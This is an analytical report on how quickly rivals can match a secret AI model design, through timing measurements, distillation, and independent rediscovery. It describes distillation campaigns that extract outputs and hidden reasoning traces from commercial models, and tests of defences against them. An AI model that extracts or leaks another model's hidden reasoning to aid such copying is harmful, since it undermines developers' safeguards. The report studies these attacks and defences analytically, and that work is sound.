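T is the time in seconds and x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. A large γ means that long prompts slow the model disproportionately. The transformer's full attention has this effect because its work grows with x². The table shows how much time another 10,000 tokens add.

| Model | Added time at 100,000 tokens | Added time at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.071 s | 0.216 s |
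| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.136 s | 0.324 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.129 s | 0.129 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.218 s | 0.218 s |

The Claude figures are constant because Epoch AI found no clear curve and used a straight line. The evidence for a straight line is strong for Sonnet, but the Opus measurements were so noisy that a curve as steep as Terra's would also fit them.

Epoch AI concludes that the two companies have made very different architectural choices, with full attention playing a much smaller part in Claude. Open-weight developers have used several methods to make response times grow more slowly as prompts get longer. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use full attention in only one layer out of four, some models use sparse attention, and others limit each token's attention to a window of recent text. Response times alone can't show which of these methods Anthropic uses, or whether it has invented another.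 A provider could also keep response times nearly proportional to prompt length by giving long prompts more chips, which would hide the extra computation.

The same test detected a change between two OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 Sol had a γ 59% lower than GPT-6 Sol's and was slower on short prompts but faster on the longest. Outsiders could measure this effect without knowing whether OpenAI had altered the attention layers or the software that runs them.

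### How a new architecture would look from outside

Outsiders can sometimes learn a model's width, and they can estimate its size to within a factor of 2 or 3 at best. Comparing a size estimate based on factual recall with one based on speed may also show whether a model has a sparse design such as mixture-of-experts. Li found that the total parameter count of such a model predicts its factual recall better than the active count does, while its speed depends mainly on the active count. A model that recalled as many facts as a dense network of 2 trillion parameters but ran as fast as one of 200 billion would probably be sparse. Both estimates are loose, so only a gap of roughly tenfold would be convincing.

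A new operation would be much harder to identify. Rivals might see high test scores, fast answers and an unfamiliar timing curve, but better data, more post-training or improved serving software could explain much of that. Many different operations would fit the same measurements. The training recipe is even harder to infer, since none of these methods measures the order of the training stages or the settings that kept a run stable. Outsiders have reproduced BDH-CQ's score, for example, without learning its update rules.

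Behaviour can still guide a search for the hidden design. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. A rival could similarly take a flat timing curve as a reason to look for a replacement for full attention, and a very fast model with a wide memory as a sign of sparsity. It would then have to find and test candidates itself.

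The earlier illustration of how long a secret lasts used an invented rate of 0.2 a year for inference from behaviour, out of a total of 1.7. If nobody could infer the design from behaviour, the average life of the secret would rise from 7 months to 8. If clues from the model's behaviour instead made independent rediscovery 50% faster, the average would fall to 6 months, even if nobody worked out the design from the outputs alone.

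A company can weaken these clues by hiding log-probabilities, charging a flat price or slowing its answers slightly. But slower answers make the product worse, and the company can't hide high test scores from customers who pay to use the model.

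## Distillation, which copies abilities without the design

A rival that cannot work out the leader's design can still copy much of what the leader's model does. In distillation, the rival trains its own model, the student, on the answers of the leader's model, the teacher.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions and filters out answers that are wrong or unreadable. It then trains the student on the rest in the ordinary way, by having it predict each next token. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, ran a small version without filtering, using 10,000 questions on mathematics, programming and general tasks. The method works with standard training software and requires no knowledge of the teacher's architecture.

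DeepSeek used distillation in January 2025 to pass on the abilities of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. According to the newsletter TheSequence, R1 generated about 800,000 worked solutions, which DeepSeek filtered and used to train six smaller open-weight models. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, while the smaller models use all their weights on every token. The training made them much better at mathematics but did not give them experts or a routing step, because a worked solution does not describe the network that produced it.

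Epoch AI compares R1 with the four student models built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The comparison uses AIME, an American school mathematics competition; MATH, a set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
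| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student did well on MATH, but small networks fell well short of R1 on the harder tests. R1 stores many more parameters than it activates for any one token, so the largest student is much smaller compared with R1 than the first column suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and how much compute it has for training.

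A teacher model can also help without supplying answers to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can have a stronger model clean its training data or grade its own model's attempts at difficult problems. Grading matters most for long tasks, such as converting a whole program to another programming language, where only a very capable model can judge the result. These uses don't reveal the teacher's design either.

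### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI based its estimate of a several-fold saving in compute on a few comparisons. It first estimated how much more pre-training an ordinary model would need to match the Qwen students. The saving was several-fold on GPQA Diamond but a hundredfold or more on MATH. Because the results differed so much, Epoch AI was suspicious of any estimate based on one test and looked for broader evidence.

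Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Neither token counts nor parameter counts convert neatly into compute.

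Epoch AI has other doubts about distillation. Distilled models may do better on the tests their developers had in mind than in general use, and OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts. A student a hundred times smaller than its teacher probably could not match its range of abilities. To reason well on many kinds of tasks, a model usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. The student's developer has to build and pay for that training itself.

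In the lag formula, distillation offsets the holder's gain just as a rival's extra chips do. If distillation gives a rival with equal compute a fivefold gain, the holder's lead from a tenfold gain is 3 months instead of 10.

The formula leaves out the time that copying takes. Suppose the holder releases its model two months after finishing it, and the rival needs three months to collect answers and train. When the rival finishes, the model it copied is already five months old, so it cannot bring its lag down to three months by copying alone. Collecting can start almost as soon as a model is released. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model, the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

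If a rival learned the secret design, it could use it in every later model and improve on it. With distillation alone, it has to copy each new release and make any further progress with its own less efficient architecture. However, CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the copied abilities, others can freely distil from its model. If that developer releases its weights, outsiders can see its model's architecture but still not the original model's.

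### Reasoning that never becomes text

Distillation works best when the teacher writes out its reasoning, so a new architecture that reasons internally could be harder to distill. BDH-CQ, for example, reworks its draft inside the network and outputs only the finished grid. A student trained on its answers would have to learn to get from the question to the solution without seeing any intermediate steps.

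Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training large models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, predicted in a speech reproduced in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026) that models in general will do more of their thinking in internal states, and that the remaining text will be stranger and less useful for training. ByteDance has built its own design, called Recycler, which reuses internal states to lose less information when a model reasons in words.

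If a secret architecture worked like this, rivals would get much less from distillation, and a student with the old design might not be able to imitate some abilities at all. This is speculation, because the teacher and the students were transformers in both DeepSeek's and Jiang's work.

### The American accusations

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said it had shortened their development times and cut costs.

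The section on DeepSeek lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and its predecessor V3. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they cannot have contributed to the original R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of both models later that year, and the agencies may have meant those, but they did not say so. They also dated the activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download.

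Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 accounts, and it has since reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the whole data set DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 contained 6.4 billion. A third of Lambert's lowest figure would be about eight times that, which is enough to make a real difference to a model.

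OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, described attempts since July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users and traced a significant part of it to people linked to Moonshot. At its peak, on 24 and 25 July, the campaign sent 16,000 requests. That is 2% of the number of solutions DeepSeek collected from R1, but the attackers wanted hidden reasoning, which is more valuable than ordinary answers.

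In October, The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), nobody has published server logs, account records or training data that would let outsiders check these claims.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in these accusations, because they sell the models in question and compete with the companies they accuse. Their accounts of suspicious traffic on their own systems are probably reliable, since they can see who asked what. But they cannot see how the answers were used, or how much worse the Chinese models would be without those answers.

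### What Chinese developers say they gain

Moonshot denies that it developed its models through distillation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. An American official, however, said the US government considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, published in The Straits Times in November, leaves little doubt that Chinese organisations train on American models' outputs. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to generate plans for teams of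 AI agents working on programming problems. Government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but do not instruct anyone to copy American models.

These examples are from published work, and many involve modest uses of older models. In another, from a November 2024 paper, Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers translated about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train a large Qwen model. The researchers, apparently Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), reported strong results on complex mathematics from this simple method, but warned that relying on it too much could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

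Zhu gives a more specific reason why ByteDance avoids distillation. Adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training quickly improves a model, but the team then can't tell whether its own pre-training was good. Without that feedback, it cannot build a method of its own. ByteDance accepts a disadvantage by following this policy, and Zhu acknowledged a clear gap between its models and those of OpenAI and Anthropic. His team also proposed the hyper-connections that DeepSeek later stabilised for V4. One company's record is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a developer learns more about architecture by training without distillation.

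CNAS considers distillation a serious strategic threat, partly because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to invest so much in it if it were not worthwhile. It also explains that the gain is hard to measure because a clean test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models do relatively well on programming and science tests and worse on abstract puzzles, which could result from distillation or from a decision to concentrate on profitable skills.

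### Defences that change the answers

Jiang tested nine ways of altering a model's answers to protect it from distillation, using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 7 billion as the student. Rewording the answers had almost no effect, and the most heavily reworded answers made the student slightly better at mathematics than the originals did. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones made the student worse at conversation but hardly affected its mathematics or programming.

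This casts doubt on one of the agencies' recommendations, to subtly alter responses when a company suspects distillation. Companies can at least limit the altered answers to suspicious accounts, so other customers still get good ones.

Removing the reasoning steps was the only change that substantially hurt the student model's performance. Its score on 500 mathematics problems fell to 31.4%, compared with 67.8% after training on the full answers. Its programming score did not fall, perhaps because a finished program already contains the logic that the student has to learn.

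The result probably overstates how well this defence works. Removing the steps also cut the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Since the teacher had solved each problem in full before the steps were removed, its correct answers should have survived. So the process may have damaged many of the answers too, leaving the student with poor training data. Jiang also notes that the student ended up much worse than before distillation, and a rival that saw this would discard the data.

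Jiang's student models trained on all answers alike. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested a student that gives more weight to the most useful answers. One defence, which adjusts the teacher's choice of words to make its answers less instructive, cut an ordinary student's score on school-level word problems from about 57% to 34%. The selective student scored 52% with the same answers. On harder problems, selective weighting raised the score from 9% to 13%, compared with about 15% with no defence. The defence also lowered the teacher's accuracy on the word problems by about 5 percentage points and made it almost three times slower.

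The models were small and the tests covered only mathematics, but the selective student was still a weak opponent because it could not submit new queries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) found that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the student is trained with reinforcement learning.

### What hidden reasoning protects

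The leading companies already hide their models' reasoning traces and show customers a summary at most. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, reports an internal experiment on how much this helps. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning traces, while the other saw what a customer normally sees, which is the final answers, tool use and reasoning summaries.

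After this training, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then gave both students reinforcement learning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact traces then did better only with the largest compute budget OpenAI tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives an account more favourable to exact traces, in which their advantage persisted at higher compute budgets.

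OpenAI concluded that hiding the traces may limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills. The experiment only partly supports this, because a rival with the resources for further training loses much less by seeing summaries instead of full traces. The remaining advantage could still matter at the frontier, where developers often let their best models use a lot of compute per answer.

Outsiders have sometimes recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models. OpenAI says tighter defences cut the average success rate of such attempts in its own tests from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. A company's test of its own defences is weaker evidence than an outside test, since new attacks may work differently.

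### Selling the model or keeping it in-house

The outputs that make a model useful to customers also make it easier to imitate, as Allouah and colleagues point out. A company that keeps its best model in-house protects it from distillation and can still use it for research, but earns nothing from selling access to it.

Withholding a model protects a company less when a competitor sells one that is equally good. Anthropic said its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. According to the sources behind the October reports, the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. When several companies have similar models, one that withdraws its own loses sales and barely slows the copiers. A company whose model had a secret architecture and unique abilities would gain the most by withholding it, because copiers could not distil those abilities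 from any other model.

The holder could also delay releasing its model. Suppose a design gives a tenfold gain, distillation is worth a factor of 3 to a rival with equal compute, and the rival needs four months after release to produce a student. If the holder releases at once, its lead is 10 months for the first four months and about 5 months after that. If it waits six months, it keeps the full lead for ten months. In the earlier illustration, a secret lasts about ten months on average, counting the rival's training run, so distillation would reduce the holder's advantage only a little. But the holder would lose six months of sales, and its customers might settle on a competitor.

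The company could also distil its secret model into a smaller one with an ordinary architecture, and sell access only to that. Rivals could then distil only the weaker model, and its response times would reveal nothing about the new design. The smaller model would be worse than the original, as the models distilled from R1 were, but it could still outperform rivals' models if the original were far enough ahead.

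## Independent rediscovery and how long past advances took to match

Distillation gives a rival some of the leader's abilities but leaves it with the older design. The rival can close the rest of the gap by finding the new design itself, or another that works as well, and no contract or court can prevent that. How soon this happens depends on how many people are looking and whether they have reason to think a better design exists.

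### Discoveries that several people make

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a summary of their paper, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, no matter who the inventor is. The best-known case is probably calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed separately.

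Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers turn to the same problem. He also noted that lists of multiple discoveries include the people who succeeded, but nobody knows how many others tried and failed. The lists therefore can't show how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time.

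Studies of all papers or patents find much less duplication than studies of famous cases. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several of them in *How common is independent discovery?* and estimates that about 2% to 3% of scientific papers are simultaneous discoveries, compared with around 0.02% of American patents. If there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that someone else has the same idea and publishes it, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is 54% to 67%.

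Important ideas attract more researchers. In structural biology, where researchers register the shape of a protein before they publish it, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy supposes that an important idea might have a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, in which case there would be only a 12% chance that nobody rediscovered it within 20 years. Ideas that look important only in hindsight are the least likely to be rediscovered, because few people try them.

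Rivals could take a short or a long time to match a secret architecture. Researchers know that a replacement for the transformer that needs less compute would be valuable, so many are looking for one. But the right design might perform poorly in small experiments, as sparse attention did in XLab's, and then most of those who tried it would drop it.

### Two cases in machine learning

Machine learning seems to meet Merton's conditions unusually well. Researchers read the same papers, which until a few years ago included most of the leading companies' work. Nearly everyone trains on Nvidia's chips or Google's broadly similar ones. These chips multiply large tables of numbers quickly but are slower at moving data, so the same kinds of design appeal to everyone. Companies also face the same obstacles, such as the amount of computation long prompts require.

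In November 2016, two groups published the same formula within about a day of each other. It addressed a problem in training neural networks, which learn through small changes to their weights. This works badly when a network has to pick one of several options at random, because a small change usually leaves the pick the same. Chris Maddison, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh, from Oxford and DeepMind, replaced the pick with a weighted blend of the options, plus an adjustable setting that brings the blend as close to a single choice as the researcher wants. Eric Jang, Shixiang Gu and Ben Poole did the same. Maddison's group called the result the "Concrete" distribution, and Jang's group called it the "Gumbel-Softmax" distribution. Both groups combined a known method of random sampling with a training trick that other researchers had published about three years earlier. Both also had ties to Google,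 but Jang's group described the discoveries as independent.

In the second case, which concerns architecture, two direct competitors, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published new forms of sparse attention within days of each other in February 2025. Both wanted to handle long prompts with less computation, and both methods divide the earlier text into blocks and select the ones most relevant to each token for full attention. DeepSeek added a compressed view of the rest of the text and a window of recent tokens, while Moonshot borrowed its selection step from mixture-of-experts. Moonshot said it was already using its version to serve customers, so it must have had the design for some time before publishing it.

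Whether that counts as one discovery or two depends on the definition, which social scientists have argued over for decades, sometimes fiercely, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. The answer matters little for a company's lead, because a rival doesn't need the leader's design, only one that saves about as much compute. These two cases have the same weakness as Ogburn and Thomas's list, though, because they show that rediscovery happens in the field but not how often.

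### A rival's success as proof

In a true multiple discovery, neither party knows what the other has done. But when a company releases a surprisingly good model, its rivals learn that such a model is possible, even if the company reveals nothing about the design.

Suppose a laboratory would have to spend $100 million on experiments to search for a better design, and success would be worth $500 million. If it thinks the search has a 10% chance of working, the expected payoff is $50 million, so the search isn't worth the cost. If a competitor's model raises that estimate to 60%, the expected payoff is $300 million, and the laboratory starts looking, even though the search is just as hard as before.

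Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile, though that history is less clear than the popular story. Roger Bannister broke four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later. But Landy had already run the mile within a few seconds of four minutes several times, so he might have broken four minutes that summer anyway. When an AI company quickly follows a breakthrough, it is similarly hard to tell whether it reacted to the news or was nearly there already.

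### GPT-3

The best-studied case is GPT-3. Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, compares it with eight similar models. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training settings in May 2020 but withheld the weights, training code and data set. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first successful deliberate copy was Meta's OPT-175B, after 23 months.

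Cottier found that compute was the main thing holding other developers back, followed by engineering expertise. Ideas were not much of an obstacle, since most became public. DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers, but he thinks they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that scaling them up would improve them so predictably. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that sped up other developers most. Interest surged when people began demonstrating the model online, not when the paper came out.

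DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, so it was not simply following GPT-3's example. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, told Cottier that the work started soon after he joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 added an organisational push. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought DeepMind's and Google's work forward by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

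Meta's 23-month lag is a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy. By Cottier's figures, the project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and the paper came out about four months after training ended. Meta therefore seems to have started about 16 months after OpenAI published. By then the final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

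Cottier also estimated how much time OpenAI would have saved the developers copying GPT-3 by publishing its code. He thinks EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B, which is smaller than GPT-3, two months sooner, with an interval of one to six months. Meta would have saved two weeks, with an interval of one to six weeks. Meta had more people with more experience, and most of EleutherAI's contributors worked part-time. Training code is written know-how, so the estimates suggest that a strong laboratory can quickly recreate a lot of know-how once it has the design. However, GPT-3 was a fairly ordinary transformer, and a design as prone to unstable training as hyper-connections might have taken Meta much longer.

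Other companies' publications filled some of the gaps. OpenAI didn't release its software for training across many chips, but Nvidia published a program for the same job, and both Meta and EleutherAI used it. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which related tools, data and smaller models spread first and make the original easier to reproduce. Such a cascade would help rivals less if the secret design were very different from the transformer, because the public tools would not fit it.

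### AlphaFold 2 and o1

AlphaFold 2 is the closest of these cases to a hidden architecture. DeepMind revealed its results in late 2020 at CASP14, a protein structure prediction contest, but gave only an outline of the method. Outsiders knew that the system compared a protein with related proteins, used attention and predicted the structure with a single trained network, but not the exact architecture, the error measures used in training or the other training innovations.

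About seven months later, a small team led from the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, on the same day that DeepMind published its full paper. On a measure of similarity to the true structure, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, according to Epoch AI, which read the scores off a chart. RoseTTAFold may have used only about half the compute, which could explain part of the gap, though Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient design. The academics had come within about ten points using their own design, and the remaining gap might have depended on what DeepMind had not yet published.

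OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, and that scores rose with more training and more thinking time. It kept the training recipe secret and hid the reasoning traces from users. Google released its own reasoning model in December. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, and published the weights and an account of the training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) already treated DeepSeek and Google DeepMind as competitors to OpenAI in reasoning models.

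Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, very speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took ten times that. So R1 did not catch up by using more compute. Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, wrote at the time that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how similar the two training recipes are, and distillation may have helped DeepSeek.

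Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model only in February 2025, so if the rumour is true, it had the method for roughly five months before releasing a model that used it. DeepMind waited longer with Gopher, which it had by December 2020 and described in a paper a year later. Because of such delays, a leader that judges rivals only by what they release will overestimate its lead.

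### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The most recent case is the fastest. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking, and within weeks OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, found GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. In the institute's tests, GPT-5.5 could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and it appeared about as good as Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out an attack.

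OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos, because pre-training alone takes weeks or months. It also seems unlikely that OpenAI distilled Mythos, since only selected customers could use it. The two companies must have been working in parallel. But both designs are secret, so the models could match because the companies had similar ideas or because they spent similar amounts. Spending is plausibly part of the explanation, given the size of Mythos.

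| Advance | What outsiders knew | What stayed hidden | First match | What the rival matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Design, size, training settings, results | Weights, code, data set | Gopher, 7 months | The result, with a better model |
| | | | OPT-175B, 23 months | The method, and roughly the result |
| AlphaFold 2 (late 2020) | Results and an outline | Exact architecture, training methods | RoseTTAFold, about 7 months | Most of the result, with its own design |
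| o1 (September 2024) | Results and the general approach | Training recipe, reasoning traces | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months | The result on several tests, and some core ideas |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | Test results | Design and training | GPT-5.5, weeks | The result on cyber tests |

The four cases are too few and too different to establish a trend, although the times get shorter down the table. GPT-3's advance came mainly from scale and o1's from training. Only AlphaFold 2 depended on a new network design that its developer was keeping secret, and its rival still fell well short of it after seven months. The table also leaves out slower cases, such as GPT-4, which stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for nearly a year.

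### Advances that nobody announces

Every company in the table announced what its system could do. A secret advance would give rivals neither proof that it was possible nor an outline of how it worked, so it should take longer to match. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 give a rough idea of how much longer. He thinks that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have built a comparable model or discovered the scaling laws behind it in about six months, with an interval of 1 to 18. Without the six months that DeepMind gained from GPT-3, Gopher would have arrived after about 13 months instead of seven. Cottier also calculates, from the trend in training compute and one researcher's recollection, that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than expected. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest a delay of months, up to about a year.

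Other ideas took much longer to find. Researchers added attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014, and three years passed before Vaswani and colleagues built a translation system on attention alone, although the job took only eight chips. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute that favoured bigger models too strongly. Most developers followed it until it was corrected in 2022, so the shared literature that helps people make the same discoveries also spread this mistake.

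Unpublished discoveries have sometimes gone unmatched for decades. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, drawing on Merton's work, recounts that Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished and that others rediscovered them without knowing of his work. One was the law relating voltage and current, which Cavendish found in 1781 and Georg Ohm published in 1827. Very few people were studying electricity then, so that 46-year gap is no guide to how long rediscovery would take in a field with thousands of researchers and billions of dollars.

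Periods when whole communities stopped exchanging results offer a better warning. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the other side fell by 85% from its pre-war level, and the topics on which the two sides published became less similar each year. Clancy also describes how Soviet mathematicians developed fields that Americans had barely touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

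Research at AI companies that stop publishing could diverge in the same way, making rediscovery rarer. It would probably diverge more slowly, because their researchers change employers and still read the open-weight developers' papers. Merton thought that others would eventually repeat a genius's discoveries, but that it would take many of them, each contributing a part. Secrecy could also prevent companies from collectively matching one brilliant team, because nobody can combine the parts if every company hides its own.

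### What this does to the life of a secret

The earlier illustration used an invented rate of 0.6 a year for independent rediscovery and a combined rate of 1.1 a year for the other routes. The next table keeps the 1.1 but replaces the 0.6 with rates calculated from the estimates above, treating each estimate as an average wait.

| Basis for the rate of rediscovery | Rate per year | Average life of the secret, all routes | Chance that it lasts a year |
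|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy's 10% a year for an important paper | 0.1 | 10 months | 30% |
| Earlier illustration | 0.6 | 7 months | 18% |
| Gopher without the push from GPT-3 (13 months) | 0.92 | 6 months | 13% |
| Cottier's guess for an unpublished GPT-3 (6 months) | 2 | 4 months | 5% |

The rates differ by a factor of 20, but a secret's average life changes only from 10 months to 4, because staff, thieves and the other routes would expose most secrets fairly soon anyway. The chance that a secret lasts a year is more sensitive to the rate.

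A company can influence how quickly rivals rediscover its advance by choosing when to reveal its success. Suppose rivals can match the advance only by rediscovering it, and that the rate of rediscovery is 0.2 a year while nobody outside knows about the advance and 2 a year after the company releases a model that proves it works. If the company releases the model at once, rivals take 6 months on average to find the design. If it keeps the model in-house for six months first, they take about 11 months from the day the model was ready, so the delay adds about five months to the company's lead.

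## Whether automated research would enlarge a lead of months

The estimates so far assume that every developer advances at a steady pace. That assumption would fail if AI systems did much of the research themselves. A company with a better model could use it to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and so finish its next model sooner. It could then use that model in the same way. Even a lead of a few months might then grow before rivals found the design behind it.

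### How a six-month lead could develop

Suppose one developer is six months ahead when its models become good enough to double its research speed. How its lead changes depends on when its rival gets the same speed-up.

If the rival follows the same path, it reaches that point six months later. By then the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in a year, and the rival half as much, so the gap in capability has grown from six months of progress at the old pace to twelve. It then stops growing, because both companies work at double speed. The rival's models still match those the leader had six months earlier. If both companies worked at ten times the old speed, a six-month delay would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

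If the rival never gets the speed-up, the gap after t months is 6 + (s − 1)t months of progress at the old pace, where s is the leader's speed relative to that pace. With s at 2, the gap reaches 18 months after a year, and the rival would need another 18 months to get to where the leader is at that point. The next table adds two cases in which the rival speeds up sooner.

| What the rival does | Gap after one year (months of former progress) | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
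|---|---|---|
| Doubles its speed at the same moment | 6 | 3 months |
| Doubles its speed six months later | 12 | 6 months |
| Works at 1.5 times the old speed from the start | 12 | 8 months |
| Stays at the old speed | 18 | 18 months |

A speed-up that everyone gets at once therefore halves the lead in calendar time, as the lag formula also implies.

Rivals can often get part of the speed-up by buying access to the leading company's best model and using it in their own research. The newsletter writer Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, mentions a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Anthropic's Claude. A leader that sells its models will usually fall in the upper rows of the table.

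The examples also overstate the effect of automated research, because it doesn't make chips arrive sooner. If compute keeps growing 5× a year and software normally improves 3× a year, doubling the speed of software research would improve software 9× a year. The leader's effective compute would then grow 45× a year, against 15× for a rival without the speed-up. By the lag formula, that adds about 5 months to the lead each year, so a six-month lead would reach 11 months after a year instead of 18.

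### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The examples assume that the leader stays at double speed, but research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out. In farming and chipmaking, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Progress could slow down even if a machine could design better machines, because each improvement might make the next one much harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, shows this in response to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that such a machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

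Cunningham and his co-authors call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster while the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Their condition for this is a product of three numbers:

a × b × c > 1

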